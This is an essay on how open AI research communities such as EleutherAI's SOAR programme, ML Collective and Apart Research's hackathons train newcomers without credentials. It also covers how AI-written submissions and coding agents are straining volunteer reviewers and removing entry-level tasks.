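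Relying on donors has its own risks. One of the MedARC projects ran on computing power from Stability AI, and Scotti recalls that when the company paused its support, volunteers had to return to their own machines and collaboration "slowed dramatically". EleutherAI had several backers, which should have made it less vulnerable if one withdrew.

### From joining in to watching

In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that there were "minimal barriers" to newcomers who wanted to watch or contribute, and that new researchers could easily join existing projects before proposing their own. When Biderman announced the institute on Reddit as StellaAthena, someone new to machine learning asked whether entry-level volunteers could help. She replied "Definitely!" and told them to come to the server and introduce themselves.

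Another reader, who had a degree in computer science and linguistics and was hoping to apply to graduate school, found the server "intimidatingly huge". They counted more than 20,000 members, with 3,000 online, and asked whether it was really possible to work with such a group. Eric Hallahan, who had started as a lurker himself, encouraged them to join and said nobody expected members to give huge amounts of time. A third commenter said more bluntly that to get something done there, a person had to lead it or follow somebody who was leading.

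By late 2026, EleutherAI was asking learners mainly to observe. The server still requires no credentials, but learners should no longer expect to take part right away.

The change is smaller than it looks, because EleutherAI had been sending beginners mixed messages for years. It opened its old *Get Involved* page by welcoming "contributors of all backgrounds and experience levels", but also warned there that beginner tasks were in short supply. In the comments on *Creating a Discord server for mechanistic interpretability*, someone who wanted a separate place for small projects quoted a rule that EleutherAI's server was "not the place to ask for technical support or beginner questions". The organisers of the new server had advertised it in one of EleutherAI's channels. The 2026 wording is less friendly than Biderman's reply on Reddit, but it probably gives beginners a more accurate idea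 of what to expect.

EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. In 2021 volunteers did nearly everything, but staff now slightly outnumber them. The institute may also have shrunk since early 2023, when it reported having more than twenty full-time researchers, though that figure may have included people paid by other organisations.

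EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* gives much larger figures, including more than 200 monthly active members, more than 150 "community researchers", over 30 countries and over $1 million given to community projects. EleutherAI does not define "active member" or "community researcher", and some of the people it counts may belong to independent groups it supports, such as UniverseTBD, which applies AI to astronomy. If all the regular volunteers and collaborators are also active members, they make up about 6% of the active membership. Most of the other members presumably talk, read or work on their own projects.

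### SOAR's first summer

EleutherAI members had noticed that many of the people arriving on their server to help had never done research, and that the server had no way of getting them started. After a conversation in the off-topic channel, they decided to organise the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), an event with no budget that would pair newcomers with mentors for a month.

EleutherAI's *Summer of Open Science*, the announcement in July 2025, was addressed to "entry-level researchers" and gave them two weeks to apply. The organisers collected 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the safety group Apart and elsewhere. They expected about 100 applications. EleutherAI later published what happened:

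| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Over 500 | n/a |
| Admitted | 142 | At most 28% |
| Still active at the end | 99 | 70% |
| Author places on the four listed papers | 27, possibly including mentors | At most 27% |

So at most one applicant in five was still taking part at the end, and at most about one in twenty became an author of a listed paper. If each person applied only once, the organisers turned away more than 350 people, more than the server's total monthly active members in 2026. SOAR gave some newcomers a way in, but far more people applied than it could take.

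EleutherAI called the 70% retention rate "surprisingly decent". Two of the 12 projects stopped after the first week, which may explain much of the loss. If the 142 people were spread evenly, about 24 were in those two projects. If all 24 dropped out, the other ten projects kept 99 of about 118 people, or 84%. This estimate is rough because EleutherAI has not said how large each project was or whether people from the two that stopped moved to others. Still, it suggests that whether newcomers stayed depended heavily on which project they got.

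There is no good figure to compare with 70%. Nobody has counted how many newcomers drop out of ordinary projects on the server, where people come and go without telling anyone. ARENA, a more selective AI safety course, had 571 applications for its eighth round and made 30 offers. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. SOAR had roughly as many applicants but took almost five times as many people, so it was bound to include more who were unsure or busy.

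By May 2026, participants had produced at least four papers for conference workshops, which are usually easier to get into than the main conference. EleutherAI says that most of these participants had never published before. The 27 author places include first authors Christian Zhou-Zheng and Nahid Alam, who led projects in the following year's programme and may also have been mentors in 2025. If they were, no more than 25 newcomers got their names on a paper.

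Only one of the four papers comes close to AI safety. It proposes a guardrail to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The others are about continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio for language models, and how models trained on images and text struggle with spatial relationships. Projects like these are a reasonable way to learn to run experiments, and some 2025 projects that did not lead to a listed paper dealt with interpretability or risks from very advanced AI. Still, someone who applied to SOAR to work on safety could easily have ended up on something else.

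EleutherAI reports that participants "who made it to the end" were satisfied, and that SOAR had helped some of them find jobs, do better in the jobs they had or get into other fellowships. It does not report what the other 43 thought. Some of them probably ran out of time, but any who left because nobody answered their questions would have the most useful opinions for improving the programme. EleutherAI also admits to "a number of rookie mistakes" in organising SOAR without saying what they were. It had been much more specific about the full disk and the merging bug in its GPT-NeoX-20B project.

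The published comments are all favourable, as one would expect. One participant, Eryawan P. Y., said the mentors had pushed him to read papers critically, design experiments systematically and know when to ask the right questions, all skills that are hard to learn from a textbook. Charles R. W., who went straight from SOAR to MATS, thought the programme had made him look like an aspiring researcher with a lot of mathematics instead of a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". Having SOAR on his application was part of what helped. An open community had given him something like a credential, though he already had a background in physics and mathematics.

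### Fewer places and more mentoring in 2026

The second edition was longer, at five weeks, but offered far fewer places. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects with room for 26 to 71 people in total, compared with the 142 admitted in 2025. Three projects were under the heading "Safety" and had 4 to 15 places. Nine more were under interpretability, though two of those were about astronomy.

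Anyone could apply to SOAR, with or without research experience, but the organisers chose people by their "ability to contribute to a project". Fifteen of the 16 projects called for Python experience, and the other called for people who could already run language models on graphics processors. For one project, applicants had to show contributions to open-source code, skill at designing experiments or strong software testing. SOAR is therefore open to people without a degree, but it isn't fully credential-free, because selection favours applicants who can already program.

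Time was another barrier. The projects called for 6 to 30 hours a week for five weeks. Someone with a full-time job might manage 6 hours a week, but 30 would bring back the problem that led EleutherAI to start paying its contributors.

The project descriptions show how much of the thinking the mentors had done beforehand. In one, Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI asked one or two people to train several sparse autoencoders on a small Pythia model, changing only the random starting point, and to measure how many features the autoencoders had in common. A feature that turns up in only one autoencoder is less likely to be a real part of the model. Two earlier studies had reached different results, and the participants would try to find out why. This is a good first project because it has published numbers to check against and a disagreement to explain. Paulo had already found that disagreement and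 decided it was worth five weeks.

Avyukth Nilajagi's project was closer to everyday safety work. An inoculation prompt is an instruction that researchers give a model before training it further, to steer it towards or away from a bad trait such as flattering its users. Training a model to test each candidate prompt is expensive, so the project looked for a cheaper way to predict which prompts would work best. Participants would measure how each prompt shifted the model's preferences, then check the predictions against real training runs. Nilajagi also said in advance that they would write up the negative result if the method predicted poorly. Beginners seldom make such plans, which make it easier to know when to stop.

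By December 2026, workshops had accepted three papers from the second edition. Only one, by Nilajagi's team on inoculation prompts, is about safety. The other two are about astronomy, including *The Great Chat in the Sky* (2026), which describes a system for connecting astronomical data to language models. The three papers have 23 author places, and mentors named on the project list hold eight. That leaves at most 15 for participants, and probably fewer. *The Great Chat in the Sky* has 14 authors, nine of whom were not listed as mentors, but the project had planned to take only one or two people. Either it grew a lot or some of the nine were outside collaborators. EleutherAI had expected retention to be lower than in 2025, but its programme page does not give the number of people who applied in 2026 or stayed to the end.

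Every SOAR project now has at least one named mentor, but supervision is still fairly thin. There were 18 mentors for up to 71 places, or about four participants each if every place was filled. Paulo and the astronomy researcher Mike Smith were each attached to four projects. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors for 98 fellows, or fewer than two fellows per mentor, over ten weeks, which is twice as long as SOAR. Outside the programme, newcomers to EleutherAI's server still depend on whoever chooses to answer them.

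SOAR participants should get more practice at designing tests and judging results than they would by lurking, and someone has agreed to tell them when they are wrong. Most get little practice at choosing a problem, though at least one 2026 project left some of that choice to its participants. They were to train a model that could translate one sky survey's data on an object into the form used by another, with a reliable estimate of the error, and to "lead project direction and make research choices with mentor guidance". The second astronomy paper, on whether such models can predict their own failures, seems to have come from this project, and its first three authors were not mentors.

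## Other open communities that train newcomers

ML Collective, another open community with a Discord server, ran short of mentors before EleutherAI did. At its *Town Hall* (2021), nearly four years before SOAR, the organisers told members that a lack of mentors was a "huge limiting step" and asked whether it was the biggest bottleneck in people's careers.

Apart Research, ML Collective and a 2023 server for interpretability projects all accept newcomers without credentials. They differ in who chooses the projects and how long the projects continue to receive criticism.

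### A lab for people without one

ML Collective grew out of a research group that started at Uber in January 2017. In June 2020, several members were still holding lab meetings although they no longer worked together. They took the name ML Collective that August and opened a Discord server in December. Unlike EleutherAI, which began in order to build a model, ML Collective began with experienced researchers who wanted to keep discussing each other's work, and then invited everyone else. Co-founder Rosanne Liu had been a founding member of Uber's AI laboratory, according to Weights & Biases' *Rosanne Liu*.

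Anyone can join the server for free. It had 2,090 members in October 2021 and more than 6,000 by the time Liu, Entezari and colleagues (2024) presented *The ML Collective Open Collaboration Social @ ICLR 2024*. They wrote that it was for people without a lab, including retired people and those not yet at university, and for people whose lab does not support them.

Members of ML Collective can bring their own projects or take one from somebody more experienced. The group asks researchers with a spare idea to write it up as a one-page "RFP" (request for plot) and present it at a "research jam", an online meeting about work in progress. Describing the graph they want to see is a useful habit because it settles much of the experiment's design. Junior researchers who have been working alone can present at the same meetings, and experienced ones also hold office hours. People come to a research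 jam to discuss other people's work, unlike those in a busy chat channel, but they may not be there the following month when a newcomer has new results.

The founders wanted people to practise together. In *Open Collaboration in ML Research*, a proposal for a conference social event, Ng, Gu and colleagues argued that researchers need more than free papers, courses and code, and that people also learn by coding, plotting, debugging and writing with mentors or peers.

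The interest groups on the server struggled to get that far. The computer vision group planned to move from understanding research to reproducing it and then producing its own. After 17 reading sessions, it had six or seven teams working on blog posts for ICLR or on a reproducibility challenge. The graph-learning group polled its members, found that most wanted to cover the basics, and started with a Stanford course.

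The reinforcement learning group gave each reader of a paper a role, such as the "hacker", who works with the code. Doing a role properly took between 5 and 15 hours, many people did not feel confident enough to try, and there was a risk that the same few would take all the roles every time. After five sessions the group went back to ordinary paper discussions and moved the coding into teams of three to five. The faster team met once to read a paper and four times to program in pairs. This is probably better training than another discussion, though the team was still replicating existing work.

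ML Collective has published little about its results. In October 2021 it reported six projects with sponsored computing power and two papers that members of its language group had submitted to ICLR, but it didn't say whether they were accepted. The *MLC Town Hall notes* (2022) record a meeting the following summer where someone suggested counting the researchers whose development the group had affected, perhaps with a regular survey. ML Collective apparently had no such count a year and a half after opening the server. At the same meeting, a college student asked for a beginners' channel because the existing channels were "really overwhelming" for someone just starting out.

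### Eight weeks to a conference paper

Liu tried something more structured when she and Krystal Maughan became the diversity chairs of ICLR 2022. In August 2021 they announced the CoSubmitting Summer, a programme to help first-time authors write a paper for the conference. They promised in *Broadening Our Call for Participation to ICLR 2022* that the first phase would have "no gatekeeping". For two weeks anyone could join a Slack workspace, look for teammates and write a proposal, and they could use starter ideas from experienced researchers.

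Each team needed at least one member who came from an underrepresented or disadvantaged background, had no research post, or had never submitted a paper to ICLR. The organisers mainly checked that teams met this rule and did not try to pick the best proposals. Teams had to report their progress at three weekly meetings, where experienced researchers could give feedback or join a team.

Liu and Maughan expected the first-timers to lead or co-lead, which gave them more practice at choosing a problem than most Pythia contributors or SOAR participants got.

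Liu and Maughan (2022), in *Reflection on the DEI Initiative at ICLR 2022*, gave these totals after eight months:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| People who joined the Slack workspace | Over 750 |
| Experienced researchers willing to mentor | Over 20 |
| Projects funded | 55 |
| Money spent | $17,650, at $200 to $500 per project |
| Papers submitted to ICLR or elsewhere | Over 15 |

If each paper came from a different project, a little over a quarter of the funded projects submitted one. That is a decent result for beginners, and very cheap at less than $1,200 per paper. There was roughly one mentor for every 37 people on Slack, but one for every two or three funded projects, so a newcomer who formed a team had a much better chance of getting help.

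Nobody published the number of papers accepted. Liu and Maughan say only that "a lot" of projects ended up at other venues. They also concede that the original plan of submitting to ICLR itself was not very feasible; the deadline was eight weeks after the announcement. Teams struggled to keep up momentum, some had conflicts, and the organisers found it hard to reimburse people in certain countries. At the closing workshop, every speaker was a first-time author with a funded project. ICLR's *CoSubmitting Summer (CSS) Workshop* (2022) promised stories of defeats as well as victories, but the organisers did not report what became of the 40 or so projects without a paper.

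The following year the same chairs, joined by Tom Burns, set an easier goal. They invited papers of no more than two pages, again with at least one underrepresented author. Each paper had at least three reviewers, who judged whether it was clear, correct and reproducible. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers Strike Back* (2023), the conference received 219 papers and accepted 194 for its archive, including 34 of the 58 it had first sent back for revision.

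Those 58 teams got criticism from several people and then a decision on whether they had dealt with it, which open servers rarely guarantee. This took 173 reviewers and 42 senior reviewers, almost one person per paper. The 89% acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality because the bar was deliberately low. The criteria also left out whether a question was worth asking, so authors could learn a lot about testing and reporting an idea but not much about choosing one.

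### A server for people who missed AI Safety Camp

The 2023 server came from a similar shortage. AI Safety Camp puts applicants into small teams, each working on a proposed project. That year's most popular project, on how language models might carry out a search, was the first choice of 46 applicants. Not all of them were rejected, but nobody seems to have published how many were. Victor Levoso took the project's popularity as a sign that many people wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. Levoso had also heard that the camp had too few project proposals, so he opened a Discord server where anyone could join, propose a project and recruit a team.

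Mechanistic interpretability attracted people from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether, many of them worried that AI could threaten human survival. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. A newcomer could therefore read much of the latest work and publish a reply to it without going through a university or a conference. In his guide to the field, Neel Nanda distinguished it partly by its "research taste".

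Levoso led the first project. DeepMind had trained a model on records of another system learning by trial and error, and reported that the model could then learn new tasks the same way. Sceptics suspected that it was only imitating the mistakes of an incompetent learner. Levoso's plan, *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, was for the team to train a small version and examine its internals to find out which was true. Levoso wanted three to five people, preferably for ten hours a week over three or four months, and thought anyone with basic computer science and some machine learning or mathematics could help. Participants didn't need credentials, but Levoso had a master's degree in computer science and had taken MATS's online training.

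This was a promising problem for beginners because it had two competing explanations and the original models had only four layers. However, the field had no standard method, so Levoso left most of the experiments open, which would have made it hard for a beginner to know what to do next. There seems to be no public record of the project's results.

Levoso later helped write *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), which studies a similar kind of question. The team trained a model with only 1.2 million parameters to find paths through a branching tree of 16 points. The model read a shuffled list of the tree's connections and had to give the path from the root to a chosen end point. It gave the full correct path for 99.7% of unseen trees.

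The team suspected that the model started from the end point and climbed the tree one level per layer. To test this, they replaced the output of an attention head, which moves information between tokens, with the same head's output for another tree. They chose trees that shared the point the head was supposed to have reached. If they were right, the swap would not hurt performance, and on paths of up to five steps the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the explanation failed for the last two layers. The team found that the model was also working backwards from several other points at once and joining the resulting pieces together.

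A learner could get a lot from this example because the researchers made a prediction and used its partial failure to improve their explanation. But it is unclear whether the project began on the server. Levoso, who listed no institution, shared first authorship with Jannik Brinkmann of the University of Mannheim and Abhay Sheshadri of Georgia Tech.

The server's reading group has a clearer record. By September 2023 it had met for 22 weeks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group* describes how members voted each week on a shortlist of four or five papers and sometimes questioned a paper's author. The group later wrote on its website that members had formed "fruitful partnerships" through it, but did not name any.

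About three years after opening the server, Levoso and another organiser, Burny, sought money to revive it. In Manifund's *Mechanistic interpretability discord events and research*, they wrote that more than 3,000 people had joined but that the server had "never been very active" for its size. The reading group was still going, and Levoso had also organised hackathons and research projects, though they did not list the results. They asked for between $500, mostly for computing, and $180,000, which would pay them both to work full-time for a year. They admitted the plan might fail because "people just don't want to use the server".

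The server lasted, but mainly as a place to read papers. AI Safety Camp had lacked people to propose and lead projects, and starting a new server did not bring in many more. EleutherAI was luckier because it had Stella Biderman, who kept finding problems for other people to work on.

### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research deals with the shortage of mentors by giving nearly everyone a little help and reserving extensive support for a few. It runs weekend AI safety hackathons, online and at local sites, that anyone can enter. *Apart Sprints* offers starter code and ideas, and staff answer questions on Discord during the event. Teams pick a project and submit a short report. Apart then invites some of them to its Studio, where they develop the report into a proposal, and a smaller fellowship programme helps people turn proposals into papers.

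JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, gives figures for each stage up to November 2025:

| Stage | Length | People | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | 48 hours | Over 5,000 | About $42 |
| Studio | 4 to 6 weeks | 45 since December 2024 | About $1,000 |
| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | 105 | About $5,000 |

The hackathon cost is based on an assumed 300 people at a $12,500 event. On these figures, a fellow costs about 120 times as much as a hackathon entrant, even before counting the free computing power that Apart's partners provide. Ongoing criticism is expensive, which explains why open servers have so little of it.

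The entrants had submitted 485 reports, or about one for every ten people. Even if every report came from a team of four, fewer than 40% of entrants would have been on a team that finished one. The share was higher at a small site in Colombia. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Most of them had never done AI safety research. Neither had the organiser, who had also never been to a hackathon. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, nine had at most taken a course or read about the field, and two had published work in it.

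The 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers, about one for every five fellows. There were about 2% as many fellows as hackathon entrants, although the fellowship is older than the Studio and some fellows may have come by another route. At SOAR, which gave newcomers a mentor from the start, at most one applicant in twenty became an author. The hackathon and SOAR figures are not really comparable, because entering a hackathon takes less commitment than applying for a month-long project. By early 2026 Apart Research was reporting more than 6,000 participants in 55 events, but still 22 papers.

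JaimeRV acknowledges that few people get through. Apart designed its programme with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", and would rather spend money on the most promising people than take everybody to the end. It also deliberately appeals to experienced scientists and engineers, so those who succeed are more likely to be skilled people changing fields than people with no background. Philip Quirke, for example, was an IT professional with no AI experience who went on to write five papers and become a research lead. Cameron Tice, who says that entering a hackathon changed his life, founded Geodesic Research, where Kyle O'Brien now works.

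Apart counts 30 people who found jobs at more than 20 organisations. JaimeRV chose the success stories for a fundraising appeal, and admits that Apart kept only limited data on people at its local sites. Organisers in Paris and elsewhere told Apart of several more career changes, so the number may be higher. Nobody knows how many of these people would have moved into AI safety anyway.

A judge reading a hackathon report sees a real result and can compare it with what other teams managed in the same weekend. But unlike a supervisor's feedback, the judge's comes after the work has ended. If the judge points out a missing control, most teams will never run it. By contrast, Hoagy Cunningham's team was still revising its paper when a reader found missing references, so the team could add them. Staff on Discord can catch some mistakes during the weekend if the team knows enough to ask.

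Hackathons also shorten Chris Olah's feedback loop. Someone who enters four in a year can choose four problems and see what happens to each, about as many as a full-time researcher might. But two days is rarely long enough to find out whether an idea is good, so people mostly learn whether they chose something small enough to finish. They also get no practice at deciding when to stop, because the deadline is fixed.

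Teams may get less feedback as the events grow. One hackathon in November 2025 drew more than 1,000 people and had 15 local groups. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams at a three-day event on AI and biosecurity in April 2026. Spending one hour on each team's report would take experts more than 100 hours.

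### Joining, reading and leading

All these groups call themselves open, but joining one doesn't always let a newcomer watch its research happen. Phang and colleagues compare them in an appendix to their paper on EleutherAI. In 2022, LAION, which builds public datasets for training image models, had a public Discord server but did a substantial part of its research on a second, private one until the work was ready to show. BigScience worked in an invitation-only Slack that outsiders could not read. Phang and colleagues describe ML Collective as a hub that connects researchers, rather than a lab in its own right.

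By this measure EleutherAI was the most open of the four. Phang and colleagues were members of EleutherAI, which gave them some reason to choose this measure, but it is still sensible for learners, because someone who sees only LAION's finished work misses the failed attempts. Apart's entrants can see other teams' winning reports, but a report from a two-day project has little room to explain the decisions behind it.

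*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes BigScience differently, as open to "any interested participant". Both descriptions can be true if BigScience readily invited people who asked to take part but closed its discussions to everyone else. In that case, a confident newcomer would hardly have noticed the restriction, but someone who wanted to watch for a few months before introducing themselves would have had to sign up first.

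Ding and colleagues follow members through four stages: discovering, joining, contributing and leading. They look at BigScience, a Mozilla working group on trustworthy AI, and The Turing Way, whose volunteers write a handbook on good data science. Leaders of all three told them that lurking was common and nothing to be ashamed of. The first contribution was the difficult step. BigScience and the Mozilla group had deadlines, so newcomers had more to do at some times than at others. People could start writing for The Turing Way at any time, but many found its software confusing, and a longer-standing member often sat down with them to guide them through it.

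That pairing is a remedy for a problem that EleutherAI and ML Collective both had, and it takes an hour or two from someone who knows the routine rather than months from a senior researcher. In 2021, ML Collective's organisers suggested something similar, "research buddies" who had been in the community a bit longer. A buddy can show a newcomer how to submit a change or present at a research jam, but probably can't tell them whether the project is worth doing.

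Members reached the last stage in small steps. A leader might ask for their opinion in a meeting, or they might work on something so long that everyone came to treat it as theirs. BigScience and The Turing Way also hired people to keep the work moving, as EleutherAI later did. But Ding and colleagues worked for organisations that supported these communities and interviewed only leaders, so they heard little from anyone who had got stuck or left. BigScience had more than 1,000 volunteers and the other two had over 400 each, but Ding and colleagues do not report how many of them ever led a project.

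## Who gets critique when anyone can submit AI-written work

None of these communities had enough experienced people to answer everyone who turned up. Until about 2023 the shortage was partly hidden, because many people who might have wanted help never produced anything. Now anyone with a language model can post a long proposal or working code to a server within minutes, and somebody experienced still has to read it.

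### How volunteers choose whom to help

The most relevant research is on open-source software, where volunteers have for decades decided which strangers to help. In *Community, joining, and specialization in open source software innovation*, von Krogh, Spaeth and Lakhani (2003) studied Freenet, a project to build an anonymous file-sharing network. They mainly used its mailing list to study why some people who posted there later got commit access, the right to change the project's code directly. Thirty developers had received it.

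Successful newcomers tended to follow what von Krogh and his co-authors call a "joining script". They took part in technical discussion in the way members expected before asking to join. Some also brought a "feature gift", a large new piece of software that usually drew on their existing knowledge.

Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, quote some of the Freenet figures. About nine in ten people who started a discussion got a reply, and the 29 who got no reply never posted on the list again. Members encouraged newcomers to find a part of the software that suited their skills in 57% of cases, but also gave them a specific task in only 17%. Submitting code mattered more than expressing interest or describing one's experience.

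Freenet's volunteers readily gave short replies, which took little effort, but kept serious help for people who had already done some work. Another study in the review found the same habit elsewhere. Newcomers who said what they had already tried got quick, useful answers. This seems a reasonable way to ration attention, though it favours people who can already program.

The evidence that silence drives people away is weaker. The 29 may have sent poor messages or had little interest to begin with. Of the other studies in the review, one found that newcomers who got a reply within 48 hours were more likely to stay, but another, on the Hadoop project, found that those who got no answer were no more likely to leave.

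In *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (2015), Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues combined the earlier review with feedback from nine students, 24 questionnaire answers and interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. They identified 58 barriers, 13 of them social. People from seven projects said it was hard to find a mentor, including one who had given up and thought "some basic handholding would have helped".

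An experienced developer said that he answered well-written questions and ignored confusing ones to see whether the person would try harder the second time. Only experienced members complained about how newcomers communicated, so some newcomers probably didn't know why nobody was answering.

### What a long post used to show

An older study of Usenet discussion groups, which Steinmacher and his co-authors cite, found that newcomers who wrote longer posts were more likely to get a reply. A long, clear message took time to write, so a reader could reasonably expect its author to make good use of an answer. A working patch (a proposed change to the code) was even better evidence of this, because its author had to understand part of the project first.

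*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) points out that the effort of preparing a contribution helped maintainers, the people who look after a project, in two ways. It reduced the number of submissions, because many people gave up before sending anything. It also meant that someone who submitted even weak work might be worth teaching. Language models weaken both effects. The second matters more to learners, because it was the reason for maintainers to spend an hour on a beginner's bad code.

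Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv, described the same problem to Singh (2025). Moderators could once tell at a glance whether a paper's author knew the field. An AI-written paper can have a sensible abstract and paragraphs, so a reader has to follow the argument to discover that steps are missing. Ginsparg suspects that good prose may even have become a bad sign. He had watched his son ask a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The chatbot produced a paper with figures and references in under five minutes, and recommended submitting it to arXiv from an institutional email address.

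*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,117 pull requests, or proposed code changes, submitted by newcomers to popular projects between July 2021 and June 2025. Their descriptions became 57% longer, with the increase starting in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Pull requests with longer descriptions were no more likely to be accepted. But the analysis pooled all four years, so it can't show whether length predicted acceptance before 2023.

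Reviewers also trust passing tests less when they think an AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code. The survey described a tidying-up change that passed its tests and was meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 20% if an AI had. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

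### Twelve hours of reviewing

Suppose four experienced members of a server each spend three hours a week on reviews, and a proper review takes half an hour. They can do 24 reviews a week, so if 24 serious newcomers each submit one piece of work, everyone gets a review.

Then 56 other people start submitting model-written work they haven't checked. This brings the total to 80, while the four reviewers still have 12 hours. The increase is proportionally about the same as the one reported by engrXiv, an engineering preprint server, where submissions rose from an average of 60 a month to nearly 200.

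| What the reviewers do | Full reviews | Serious newcomers who get one |
|---|---|---|
| Pick submissions at random | 24 | About 7 |
| Skim everything for three minutes and spot every serious one | 16 | 16 |
| Skim everything for three minutes but can't tell them apart | 16 | About 5 |

Skimming takes four of the twelve hours, so even reviewers with perfect judgement leave a third of the serious newcomers without a review. If polished writing keeps reviewers from telling which submissions come from serious newcomers, skimming is worse than choosing at random.

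In practice, reviewers' hours aren't fixed either. engrXiv worries about its volunteer moderators burning out, and reviewers can also save time by explaining less. In the survey, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Of the 195 people who gave a usable answer about how they communicate, 54 described becoming blunter or teaching less. One had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, and now helped newcomers only after they showed that they understood their change. These reviewers may not be typical, since Rahman and colleagues recruited some of them from projects already known to receive AI-written code.

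Low-quality AI-written submissions have been spread very unevenly across projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop" or something similar. They found 1,786, in only 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Many projects don't use such labels, so the real total must be higher. A quarter of the labelled pull requests were in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. It is apparently an obvious target because it attracts people who want to get into machine learning.

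Maintainers accepted only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, and closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. Raskin and colleagues write that most of the rejected pull requests got no explanation, but their table shows 439 without one, or about a quarter. Either way, hundreds of people got no critique with their rejection.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025, LessWrong, the forum where Hoagy Cunningham's team had announced its sparse autoencoder paper, had a policy on AI-written posts. People may use a model as an assistant if they add significant value, check every claim and vouch for the result. As a rough guide, they should spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. This puts some of the work back on the author, though moderators can't check how long anyone took. Authors can also put unedited AI text in a labelled section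 that readers click to open, as long as the post makes sense without it.

Raemon, who helps run the site, argued that it isn't enough for a post to be true, because moderators also need to be able to verify it with little effort. Raemon also thought that models wrote too badly for the site, which is a much weaker argument now than in early 2025. Another commenter argued that, whatever the quality of the writing, readers can get a model's opinion whenever they like but can learn what a particular person thinks only from that person.

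One user compared two of their own comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes and the unaided one had 1. Someone replied that the unaided comment was better and that the other might have earned a warning. This is only one case, but many open forums use votes to decide what people read, and here voters favored the more polished comment.

Preprint servers have been stricter. In September 2025 arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions, and its rejection rate had been climbing since 2023, mainly because of first-time submitters. At the end of October its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers without proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. This is hard on newcomers without computing power, because a literature review can be a practical first project for them. engrXiv now examines suspected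 AI-written papers more closely and may ask "independent researchers" to verify their identity. It says it is reluctant to restrict people without an institution, and admits that the checks will catch some legitimate work.

Software projects mostly allow AI but attach conditions. Of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects that one team examined, 118 had an AI policy, and about half of those policies required people to disclose AI use. In April 2026, the physics collaboration ePIC proposed a milder policy for its own software, which would let contributors use any tool and encourage them to be open about it (ePIC, 2026). Voluntary disclosure may not help much, since only 14% of the people whose pull requests maintainers flagged as slop had mentioned AI at the start. But that sample leaves out people who disclosed AI use and did good work.

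The strongest argument for a warmer welcome is in *Eternal November* (April 2026), a post by Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. The title alludes to 1993, when a surge of new users overwhelmed Usenet's volunteers and permanently changed its culture. The Conservancy dates the new surge to November 2025, when AI coding tools became much more useful. It urges maintainers to find out what these newcomers want, teach them to write software that others can maintain, and accept that some only want a private version for themselves. It agrees that AI slop is at best raw material for a contribution.

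The post is right that many of these people mean well, and that projects have complained for decades about getting too little help. But teaching them takes time that the slop is already using up, and the post offers little to replace it beyond some public video chats. In June the charity followed it with *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026), which is addressed to contributors. Starting with contributors seems better, because maintainers don't have to check what contributors have already checked.

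### When an agent can do the entry task

EleutherAI's early newcomers got help and authorship partly because they scraped data, fixed bugs and ran benchmarks that nobody else had time for. AI agents can now do much of this work. Project leaders once gained from spending an hour teaching a beginner, who would then do a week of dull work. They may now find it quicker to instruct an agent.

Hoshikawa and colleagues have some evidence that entry tasks are getting scarcer. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue", and across the 37 projects, the share of issues with this label fell by 31% after January 2024. Newcomers still took up about 27% of the labelled issues, but the share of their code that projects accepted fell from 62% in the year to June 2023 to 42% two years later. AI may not be the main cause. Only seven projects individually showed a clear fall in labelling, and Hoshikawa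 and colleagues call the link with AI anecdotal. However, two of the seven, yt-dlp and Godot, were fighting spam at about the time they stopped labelling tasks.

Beginners also face more competition for the tasks that remain. Of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers closed 76 because somebody had already submitted the same change. A beginner who spends a week on an easy bug while learning the code may well find that several people using agents submitted fixes on the first day.

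None of these studies measured what newcomers learned, but it is fairly clear what newcomers could miss by giving a task to an agent. Mohammad Aflah Khan's first job on Pythia was to get a bias test working on a kind of model it wasn't designed for. Someone who asks an agent to do this gets the score without finding out how easily a different choice in adapting the test would have changed it. Such tasks also gave observers a way to become colleagues, and EleutherAI now asks learners mainly to observe.

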